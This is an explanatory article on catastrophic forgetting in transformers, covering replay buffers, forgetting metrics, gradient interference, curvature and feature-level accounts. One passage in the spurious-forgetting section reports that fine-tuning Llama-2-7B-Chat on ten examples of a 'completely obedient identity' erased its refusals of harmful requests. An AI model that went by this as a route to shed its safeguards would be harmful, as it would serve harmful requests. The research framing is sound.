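# Catastrophic forgetting in transformers trained on a sequence of tasks, and how a small replay buffer reduces it

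## Training on one task after another: forgetting, replay and how both are measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of performance on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. It affects transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as it did the much smaller networks of the 1980s. The most common remedy is replay, in which the network also trains on some examples from the earlier tasks while it learns the new one. These examples usually come from a small store called a replay buffer. Forgetting and replay are both studied in continual learning, which means training one model on several tasks or data sources in order, with little or no access to the earlier data.

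Transformers can forget an earlier task almost completely. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained two kinds of transformer on three closely related symbolic puzzles, one after another. Both kinds solved the first puzzle perfectly at the length they had trained on. Once training moved to the next puzzle, accuracy on the earlier one fell to nearly 0%.

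### Early history

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network 17 addition problems involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of loss in models of recognition memory in 1990. Researchers had expected milder forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one.

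Interleaving the tasks avoids the problem. Anthony Robins reviewed "rehearsal", the practice of mixing old items into new training, in 1995, but deep-learning researchers were slow to adopt it in this simple form. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored old examples and constrained each training step not to raise the loss on them. They did not train on the examples directly because they expected the network to overfit such a small set. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained directly on stored experience in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from reward, and found only slightly more forgetting when the buffer kept about one experience in 200. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, compared direct training with a faster version of the constraint method on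 four image benchmarks. Direct training gave higher average accuracy on all four, even with one stored image per class.

### What the tasks share inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights fall into four groups:

- The embeddings are a table that turns each token into a vector.
- Attention moves information between positions, by adding to each token's vector a weighted sum of vectors computed from other tokens.
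- The feed-forward layers transform each position's vector separately.
- The output layer turns the final vector into one score for every possible next token, or for every class if the job is classification.

Attention and feed-forward layers alternate many times between the embeddings and the output layer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes code for the whole computation in about ten lines. Researchers call the vector that reaches the output layer the input's features or representation.

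All tasks normally share the same embeddings, attention weights and feed-forward weights, so training on a new task changes weights that an old task also uses. Sometimes each task has its own output layer, but the other weights are still shared.

### Three settings, and continued pretraining

Whether such a split is possible depends on what the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. A standard toy problem, which divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, shows the difference.

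In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each image belongs to, so it only has to choose between, for example, zero and one. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same across tasks, such as even or odd, but the kind of input changes and the model is not told the task. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all ten digits, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

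In the task-incremental setting, the model is told which task each input belongs to, so training a separate network for each task can easily avoid forgetting. The challenge is to do better than separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common. Separate networks are not enough for class-incremental learning, because the model must also work out which task an input belongs to.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an already pretrained language model on a new domain or language. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large and mostly English collection. They then continued with either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Continued pretraining has no class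 labels, and the "old task" is a broad distribution of text that supports many abilities at once. Of the three settings, it is probably closest to the domain-incremental one, since the output vocabulary stays fixed while the text changes. The old data often still exists, but people avoid retraining on everything because of the cost.

### Accuracy: the matrix and what it yields

For labelled tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced a set of measures that later work still uses. After the model finishes each task, they test it on all the tasks, including those it has not yet trained on, and record the results in a matrix, where A(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. The invented example below has three tasks of two classes each, and an untrained model scores 0.50 on all of them.

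| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.67.

Backward transfer measures how later training changes accuracy on earlier tasks, and a large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting. It is the average of A(T,j) − A(j,j) over every task j except the last, where T is the number of tasks, A(T,j) is the final accuracy on task j, and A(j,j) is the accuracy just after training on it. In this example, backward transfer is [(0.50 − 0.80) + (0.60 − 0.90)] / 2 = −0.30.

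Chaudhry and colleagues define average forgetting as the drop from the model's best accuracy on a task before the final round of training to its accuracy after that round, averaged over the earlier tasks. For task j, the drop is max A(l,j) − A(T,j), with the maximum over all l below T. In the example, average forgetting is [(0.86 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.60)] / 2 = 0.33. This is larger than the magnitude of backward transfer because accuracy on task 1 rose while the model was learning task 2, and that gain was later lost too. The signs also differ, which matters when comparing papers, since a loss of accuracy makes forgetting positive and backward transfer negative.

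Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a task the model has not yet trained on. It equals the mean of A(j−1,j) − b(j), where b(j) is the untrained model's accuracy on task j. Here it is [(0.52 − 0.50) + (0.56 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.04. Many authors use the term more loosely to mean faster learning of a new task. Redman and colleagues, for example, compare how soon a model reaches high accuracy on its first and second puzzles.

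Average accuracy alone is a poor measure of forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed. The first model has forgotten the first task, while the second lacks plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. The scores also need a reference, usually joint training, in which a model trains on the data of all tasks at once. If joint training also gives a poor score on the first task, forgetting is not the only problem.

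### Loss on old data, in nats

In continued pretraining, researchers mostly track the loss on held-out old text. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If it rises by r nats, the geometric mean of p is multiplied by e^(−r).

Ibrahim and colleagues' 405-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.17 nats on the Pile before further training. Without replay, that loss rose to 2.44 after training on SlimPajama, and to 3.56 after training on German instead. The typical probability of the right token therefore fell from about 11% to 9% with SlimPajama and to 3% with German. A model trained jointly on the Pile and German had a Pile loss of 2.26, so only about 0.09 of the 1.39-nat rise with German seems to come from fitting both languages into one model, and the rest from training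 on them in sequence.

It is less clear how closely a rise in loss tracks lost ability. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, treat the loss on pretraining data as a proxy for general knowledge. *Replay on Demand* (2026) also measures forgetting as the rise in loss over the pretrained model, but warns that this is not equivalent to a loss of capability. In its experiments on Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, which used a substitute text collection in place of the original data, the loss tracked benchmark results less closely, particularly on reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues' results show the same mismatch. After training on SlimPajama, the Pile loss was 0.27 nats worse, yet the average score on English benchmarks rose from 33.95% to 34.93%, a difference they consider likely to be noise. After training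 on German, the score was 29.20%, a drop that is harder to dismiss as noise.

Another way to measure forgetting is to compare the old and new models' outputs directly. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and penalise it with the KL divergence. This is the average of ln p_old − ln p_new over text sampled from the old model, where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models assign to the text. The divergence is zero only if the two models make identical predictions, so it can reveal a change even when the loss has stayed the same.

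### Outputs and features: shallow and deep forgetting

When a network gives wrong answers on an old task, its features may have lost the information the task needs, or its output layer may no longer use that information correctly. To tell these cases apart, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, split the network into a feature map and a linear output layer. They freeze the feature map and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the features of the old task. If the probe succeeds where the model's own output layer fails, the features still contain the information the task needs.

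Shallow forgetting is a loss in the model's outputs that a linear probe can recover, while deep forgetting is a loss in the features themselves that no linear probe can recover. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure shallow forgetting as A(i,j) − A(j,j), and deep forgetting as the same difference in probe accuracy, A\*(i,j) − A\*(j,j). If the model's accuracy on an old task falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while probe accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.88, the two values are −0.30 and −0.04. The first value includes any deep forgetting, so the recoverable loss is roughly the difference between the two, or 0.26. This difference can be large when the buffer is small.

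The probe needs labelled data from the old task, which a continual learner may no longer have. Because the probe is linear, it can also miss information that the features encode nonlinearly.

### Replay as an algorithm

The version of replay that Chaudhry and colleagues tested repeats four steps:

1. Take 10 new examples from the current task.
2. Draw 10 examples at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on all 20 together.
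4. Update the buffer with the new examples.

With replay, each training step reduces a combined loss, L_total = L_new + λ L_replay, where λ sets how much the old data counts. If the new and old batches are the same size and their losses are averaged equally, λ is 1. If old data makes up a fraction p of a single mixed batch, the average loss is (1 − p) L_new + p L_replay. Dividing by 1 − p gives λ = p / (1 − p), so λ is about 0.01 when p is 1%.

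The weight can also be set independently of the number of examples. By default, Marek and colleagues use a separate replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new examples, so a fifth of all the examples are old. In some experiments they set λ to 10. They also test self-generated replay, which replaces stored examples with text sampled from the model before the new training.

Step 4 needs a rule for which examples to keep, since the buffer holds only m examples and the stream's length may be unknown. A common choice is reservoir sampling, which stores the first m examples. When example n arrives after that, the algorithm draws a whole number r at random from 1 to n. If r is at most m, the new example replaces the one in slot r; otherwise the algorithm discards the new example.

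Each of the n examples seen so far then has the same chance, m/n, of being in the buffer. The new example enters with probability m/n by construction. Suppose each earlier example was in the buffer with probability m/(n − 1). The new example overwrites any given slot with probability 1/n, so a stored example stays with probability (n − 1)/n. Each earlier example is therefore still in the buffer with probability m/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = m/n. With 1,000 slots, the 2,000th example enters with probability one half and the 100,000th with probability 1%. For language models, *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) applies the same rule to fixed-length chunks of tokens.

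When the buffer is tiny, reservoir sampling can by chance remove every example of a class. A ring buffer avoids this by giving each class its own slots and overwriting the oldest example in them. On 17 tasks of five image classes each, Chaudhry and colleagues measured 56.2% average accuracy with a ring buffer and 53.1% with reservoir sampling when the buffer had room for one example per class. With room for 13 per class, the ring buffer reached 64.3% and reservoir sampling 68.5%.

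### Stored fraction and replay share

"One per cent replay" can refer to two quantities. The stored fraction is the share of an earlier task's training data that the buffer keeps. The replay share is the share of examples or tokens in the current training run that come from earlier data.

Suppose an old task and a new task each have 100,000 examples, and the model trains on the new task for one pass. In one design, a buffer keeps 1,000 of the old examples (1%) and supplies half of every batch. The model makes 100,000 draws from the buffer, so it sees each example about 100 times. In another design, 1% of every batch comes from a vast old corpus instead of a small buffer. The model then sees about 1,010 old examples, nearly all different and most only once. The two designs use almost the same number of distinct old examples, but old data makes up 50% of training in the first and 1% in the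 second. The model may therefore memorise the few buffered examples in the first design, while the second may include too little old data to preserve the old behaviour.

Published experiments vary just as widely. With one slot per class, the image experiment of Chaudhry and colleagues had a stored fraction of about 0.2% by the end (85 of 42,500 images) and a replay share of 50%. Redman and colleagues report that a stored fraction of 1% of past training data nearly eliminates forgetting. Bethune and colleagues make a similar claim, but for a replay share of 1% instead, meaning that each training example has a 1% probability of coming from the pretraining corpus rather than from the new data.

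Ibrahim and colleagues also report replay shares, and they hold total computation fixed, so replayed tokens displace new ones. At 5% replay, a budget of 100 billion tokens consists of 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues report stored fractions instead. When they balance batches so that every class appears equally often, the replay share is far higher than the stored fraction and grows with the number of tasks. By the fifth equal-sized task, four fifths of each batch is old data, even if the buffer holds few old examples.

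## First view of the cause: new training overwrites shared weights

The most direct explanation of catastrophic forgetting is that training on a new task moves the shared weights away from values that suited the old one. This explanation applies to any network that learns by small gradient steps, including transformers. With little more than calculus, we can also use it to estimate how much each step harms performance on the old task.

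### What one training step does to the old loss

Write θ for the model's weights, L_A for the loss on the old task and L_B for the loss on the new one. Their gradients, g_A and g_B, list the slope of each loss with respect to every weight. A step of gradient descent on the new task changes the weights from θ to θ − η g_B, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the change in the old loss is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights:

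L_A(θ − η g_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The error in this estimate is of order η². When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive and training on the new task also lowers the old loss, but when they oppose each other, the old loss rises. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls these cases synergy and interference, and replaces g_B with the actual update. This replacement matters for transformers because people usually train them with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

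*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds the total rise in the old training loss over a training run by the accumulated inner products, weighted by the learning rate, and the squared learning rates. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's constraint method works on the same quantity by altering any step whose inner product with the gradient on stored examples would be negative.

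Interference between language tasks can be large. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training the language model Qwen3 on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 32.5 points. Training only on the medical examples with moderate gradient values reduced the drop to 2.5 points. The accuracy figures alone do not prove that opposing gradients caused the drop, since the model might also have learned to answer in the style of the medical questions.

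### When two examples conflict

A single linear layer shows what makes two gradients oppose each other. The layer computes z = Wx from an input vector x. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output z, or the "error" for short. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δ(i) x(j). For an old example a and a new example b, multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and summing gives

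Σ δ_a(i) x_a(j) δ_b(i) x_b(j) = (x_a · x_b)(δ_a · δ_b)

A step on example b therefore changes the loss on example a by about −η times the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the errors. If the inputs are orthogonal, the loss on a doesn't change, however large the error on b. When the loss on a rises, it is usually because the inputs are similar but their errors push the output in opposite directions.

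Suppose the layer chooses between two classes, with x_a = (1, 1) and x_b = (1, 0.5), so the input similarity is 1.5. The old example belongs to class 1, and the model gives that class a probability of 0.6. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so δ_a = (−0.4, 0.4). The new example belongs to class 2, and the model gives that class a probability of only 0.3, so δ_b = (0.7, −0.7). The error similarity is −0.56, and its product with the input similarity is −0.84. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the old loss rises by 0.084 nats, and the exact rise is 0.089. If the new example had belonged to class 1, δ_b would have been (−0.3, 0.3) and the old loss would have fallen by about 0.036.

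The same product appears in every layer of a deep network. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) derives the rate of forgetting under squared loss as a sum over pairs of one old and one new example. Each pair contributes the old example's error times the new example's error times a measure of their similarity. This measure is a sum over layers, where each layer contributes the similarity of the two activations entering it times the similarity of the two gradients backpropagated to it.

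In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward matrices act at every token position, so the sum also runs over pairs of positions. In the embedding table, by contrast, each token uses its own row, so the input similarity of two different tokens is zero. If the output layer does not share the embedding table's weights, a plain gradient step on German text does not change the embeddings of English tokens absent from that text. The same step can change the attention and feed-forward weights used for English, because every token passes through them.

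### Damage near an old optimum

A model that has finished training on the old task sits near a minimum of L_A, where g_A is close to zero. The first step on the new task then does almost no harm to first order. Harm builds up as the weights move away. After a displacement Δ, the old gradient has grown to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_A at the starting point. Adding up the effect along a straight path gives

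L_A(θ + Δ) − L_A(θ) ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here κ is the curvature of the old loss along the direction the weights move. A displacement of length 0.1 raises that loss by 0.5 nats if κ is 100, but by 0.005 if κ is 1. Two models whose weights move equally far can therefore forget very different amounts.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes how the combined loss on both tasks changes during class-incremental training. The loss falls quickly at first, because the new task improves while interference is still small. It then levels off, and finally rises as the growing damage to the old task outweighs the remaining gains on the new one.

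*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used the quadratic approximation to argue that a wide, flat minimum on the first task leads to less forgetting. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the worst case under this approximation as ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. Forgetting is usually less than this because the new task need not move the weights in the direction of greatest curvature.

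Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) report the best test on language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter transformer on 192 billion tokens with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, and again with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They then trained both models on program code. When the two models had the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model. They measured the Hessian and found lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning in the SAM model. They attribute its smaller rise in loss to this lower curvature, rather than to its weights moving a shorter distance.

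The effect carried over to a model with a billion parameters, though less evenly. A short phase of sharpness-aware training reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31% when the model was later trained on one set of maths problems, but did not help when it was trained on music data. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and by more at higher learning rates, so it is better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

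The formula is exact in the simpler setting of *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026), where a linear output layer is trained with squared loss on fixed features. Forgetting then equals ½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ, where Σ_A is the average of φφᵀ over the feature vectors φ of old inputs. So only movement along directions that old inputs activate causes forgetting.

In one of Störk's experiments, two tasks required different outputs along shared directions. Ordinary gradient descent raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Restricting the update to directions that the old task did not use kept its loss at practically zero, but left the new task with a loss of 13.94. So some interference is a conflict between the tasks themselves, and no choice of update direction can remove it. The fixed-feature estimate becomes less accurate once all the layers train. Its correlation with measured forgetting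 was about 0.93 to 0.95 in a shallow network and about 0.4 in deeper ones.

### Features as directions

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage in terms of what the network represents. In this paper, a feature is one pattern or concept, such as "yellow", that a layer encodes as a direction, rather than the whole vector that reaches the output layer. The layer's activation is a sum, a(x) = Σ f_i(x) φ_i, where f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input and the feature vector φ_i sets the direction and strength of its encoding. Layers often encode more features than they have dimensions, so the feature vectors overlap.

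How cleanly later layers can read a feature depends on its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, their inner product is 0.5, so each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If new training halves the length of one, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to about 0.94.

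Masip and colleagues call the shrinking of a feature vector "fading". Fading and increased overlap between feature vectors both reduce capacity, and later layers cannot undo that loss. New training can also rotate or rescale a feature vector without changing the weights that read it. Those weights then pick up the wrong signal, even if the feature is as distinct as before. A new readout can repair this damage. The difference between lost capacity and a misread feature is close to the distinction between deep and shallow forgetting, but it applies at any layer.

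To see what drives these changes, they analyse a toy model that adds up its feature vectors and reads the result with a single vector w, giving the prediction ŷ. Under squared loss, their result for the average update to a feature vector on the new task simplifies to

change in φ_i = −η E[(ŷ − y) f_i] w

where y is the correct output and E is the average over the new task's data. This is again an error multiplied by an input. If feature i never appears in the new data, f_i is always zero and its vector stays put, so the best case is a pair of tasks with no features in common. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can still make the unused feature fade. The analysis gives the worst case as shared features that count towards one answer in the old task and the opposite answer in the new one.

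Experiments on five successive tasks, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, largely agreed with this view. Tasks with separate features interfered little, while shared features lost capacity through both overlap and fading. The damage grew with the number of readouts, because more readouts leave fewer directions for a feature vector that avoid them all.

Depth also made forgetting worse. When Masip and colleagues put more linear layers before the features, tasks with shared features lost most of their capacity. Even tasks with separate features began to forget, apparently because their feature vectors grew longer and the old readouts decoded them incorrectly. Depth may have this effect because each feature depends on several layers of shared weights, and a change in any layer can alter it. The added layers had no nonlinearities, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect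 would be in a real transformer.

They also studied a small six-layer vision transformer. It learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as five tasks of two classes, each with its own output layer. To follow features from one task to the next, they trained a crosscoder, which finds a shared set of sparse features in the activations of several models and learns a separate vector for each feature in each model. They tracked the five most important features of each task in the last layer.

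Accuracy on old tasks fell while the overlap between features stayed fairly stable. The feature vectors mostly grew while the model was learning their task and shrank afterwards, which suggests fading. As a check, Masip and colleagues built new classifiers from the changed feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. This should have restored the old accuracy if misreading had been the only problem, but it did so only for the first task and barely helped the others.

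That result is evidence that information was actually lost, but it does not show how much. The rebuilt classifier used the features the crosscoder had found, and a linear probe might recover more. Masip and colleagues treat the case study as preliminary. When all ten classes shared a single output layer, they saw more overlap, and the feature vectors shortened less abruptly.

### Which pairs of tasks interfere most

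The product of input similarity and error similarity predicts little forgetting when tasks are very different, because their activations barely overlap, and when tasks are nearly identical, because their errors agree. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) reached this conclusion in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* after two experiments that seemed to contradict each other.

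In one experiment, a network first learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, or two kinds of animal. It forgot less when the second task used the same category, objects or animals, as the first. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then trained on two more classes from one of those categories. It forgot more about the original classes that resembled the new ones.

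Ramasesh and colleagues argue that the similarity between tasks depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on ships and trucks has not learned to represent animals differently from objects, so an animal task still activates many of the same features. After training on both animals and objects, the network represents them more differently, and the dissimilar task causes less forgetting. To test this, the researchers blended the images and labels of an old task with those of a dissimilar one in varying proportions, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

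Masip and colleagues found a similar pattern in their toy model. With no shared features, forgetting was close to zero. With all features shared, the relative performance loss was 0.21 when the features played the same role in both tasks and 0.33 when they played opposite roles. The loss was highest, at 0.36, for a kind of partial similarity in which the old features were active in the new task but roughly irrelevant to its answers. Training then disturbs those features, and nothing in the new task preserves them. This seems a plausible description of much fine-tuning on narrow data.

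This kind of similarity depends on the model's activations and errors, so it cannot be determined from a description of the tasks alone. The same pair of datasets may interfere in one model but not in another.

### Which layers change most

The formula for a deep network divides the damage among the layers, but does not predict which layers will be damaged most. In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues found that most of the damage was near the output. They trained three types of convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each set. Activations in the lower layers hardly changed during the second task, while those in the higher layers changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task reduced accuracy on that task only slightly.

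They also reset blocks of layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the highest shared layers restored much of the old accuracy, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers helped far less. Training on the second task did not change the old task's own output layer, so this damage came from the shared weights beneath it. Replay and a penalty on changing weights that mattered to the old task both reduced the change mostly in the higher layers.

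Masip and colleagues' vision transformer only partly fits this pattern. Features in its last layer lost capacity, but features in the two earlier layers they examined gained it. The studies differ in architecture and in what they measure, and a layer's overall activations can stay similar while individual features become stronger. It seems safe to expect serious damage near a transformer's output, but less safe to assume that its early layers don't change.

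### Scale and pretraining

If overlap between tasks causes interference, models that keep different inputs further apart should forget less. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found this in image models pretrained on about 14 million labelled images. After training on two CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, a vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Convolutional networks trained from scratch forgot more than pretrained ones, even when training of the pretrained networks was stopped early to match their starting accuracy. Making the networks trained from scratch larger gave no clear benefit.

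The average overlap between representations of classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a convolutional network trained from scratch and 0.466 in the same network after pretraining, where 0 means orthogonal. Larger pretrained models also had less overlap. In a smaller test on language models with up to 8.6 billion parameters, the larger ones did better on film reviews and Wikipedia text learned in sequence.

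The models forgot the pretraining task more than the tasks they learned after it. The largest vision transformer's accuracy on the pretraining task fell from 47.7% to 43.0% after training on CIFAR-10, and to 30.2% after training on photographs of house numbers. The largest convolutional network's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 0.3% after training on the house numbers. This kind of forgetting is often the most important for a language model, because its general abilities come from pretraining.

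Graldi and colleagues later narrowed the claim about size by varying how much convolutional networks change their internal features during training. Extra width reduced forgetting only when it made those features change less, and it did not help where they changed substantially. This may explain why earlier studies of width disagreed. Some, including the 2020 experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues, found almost no effect. Graldi and colleagues did find that width helped when the first task was varied enough to act like pretraining, because later tasks could then reuse the features learned from it.

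The effect of longer pretraining is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that earlier researchers attributed the resilience of pretrained models partly to flatter regions of the loss. But Watts and colleagues found that as language models trained on more tokens with AdamW, curvature along the fine-tuning direction increased and the models became easier to damage. The 2022 image experiments found no such harm, but they measured forgetting of a task learned after pretraining, while Watts and colleagues measured forgetting of the pretraining data.

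### What overwriting leaves unexplained

The gradient and curvature formulas predict how much the loss on old tasks rises, but not how much of the forgetting is shallow. In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, when tasks shared half their features and those features were mostly irrelevant to the new task, the relative loss of performance was 0.26. With a newly trained linear probe it was only 0.12, so more than half of the forgetting was shallow.

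The hardest fact to explain under this view is that a seemingly lost skill often returns after very little retraining. If new training had erased the skill, relearning it should take about as long as learning it the first time.

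## Second view of the cause: the knowledge remains but the model no longer reaches it

When a lost skill returns after brief retraining, the model may have kept the underlying knowledge while new training disrupted the steps that turn it into an answer. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "spurious forgetting". It divides performance on a task into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

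One of their examples is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially scored 100% on a safety test of harmful requests. Training it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity cut the score to 0%. Ten passes on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. Ten examples seem unlikely to have erased the effect of extensive safety training. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples may be enough to teach it again.

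### Facts the model cannot guess

To rule out fresh learning, Zheng and colleagues used their Biography dataset, which describes 200,000 fictitious people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a small transformer from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people. In Task 0, the model learned to answer questions about people covered in that training, so it had to learn the question format but no new facts. In Task 1, the questions were about 20,000 new people, so the model had to learn facts about them as well.

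Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the second half. The two halves had no facts in common, so this retraining could restore the way of answering but could not teach the answers to the second half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of Task 1, which shows that almost all the facts had survived. But the recovery used half of the old task's data, so it does not show that a very small buffer would be enough.

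At the start of Task 1, the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps also changed the weights within nearly the same subspace as Task 0 training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the bottom layers in almost orthogonal directions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bottom layers are crucial for task alignment, because a small shift there accumulates as it passes through every layer above.

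They therefore froze the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, during Task 1. All results below come from runs that reached more than 99% on Task 1.

| Training on Task 1 | Final accuracy on Task 0 |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 11.2% |
| Penalty on changing weights important to Task 0 | 13.5% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, with early stopping | 44.2% |
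| Replay, stored fraction 20% | 76.9% |
| Replay, stored fraction 50% | 80.6% |

Even with 20% of the old data stored for replay, the first training steps undid the Task 0 alignment, and the model regained it later in the run. Freezing layers was less effective than replay and can also hinder new learning. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B new facts in ten successive batches, freezing the bottom three layers reduced the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%.

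*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that task alignment often depends on only the first few tokens of an answer. If the model gets those tokens wrong, the whole answer can be wrong even if the model still holds the fact.

### A shift shared by all the old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model's recall of lost facts can partly recover without any old data. They trained a transformer on two sets of fictitious people, A and B. The attributes of the people in A came from one half of the possible answers, and those of the people in B came from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly eroded. When the new answers came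 from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily.

Their explanation uses the same product of input similarity and error similarity as the overwriting view. Questions about hometowns all have similar wording, so every old fact's input overlaps with every new one by some amount α. The early errors also have a common part, because they all push probability towards the same half of the answers. In a simplified model, the feature vector h_a of an old fact then changes at each step by about

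Δh_a ≈ −η α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. This change is the same for every old fact. The differences between the old facts survive, but the answers from A's half now lose to those from B's half.

The recovery depends on normalisation, the operation in a transformer that rescales each feature vector to a standard length. As the common shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, shrinking those parts becomes harmful, so training reverses the shift. The model can then reach the old facts again, although smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the final erosion.

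When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in output scores from the scores for each old fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it already knew. Its recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random attributes of invented people. When the new facts linked real products to their makers, recall did not recover by itself. The type of product gives a clue to the maker, so the average change in scores remained useful for the new task.

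In both cases, removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This evidence comes from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways.

### Output rows for tokens the new text lacks

Continued pretraining on a new language can cause a different loss of access, in the output layer. This layer has one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the final feature vector h. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) argue that much forgetting comes from the rows of tokens that rarely appear in the new text.

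They trained six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay. In each run they froze one group of weights at its pretrained values and measured how much this reduced the rise in loss on English and code. In five of the six settings, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting without reducing the learning of Korean. These weights belong mostly to tokens that are rare in the Korean text. Freezing input-embedding weights with equally small gradients made almost no difference.

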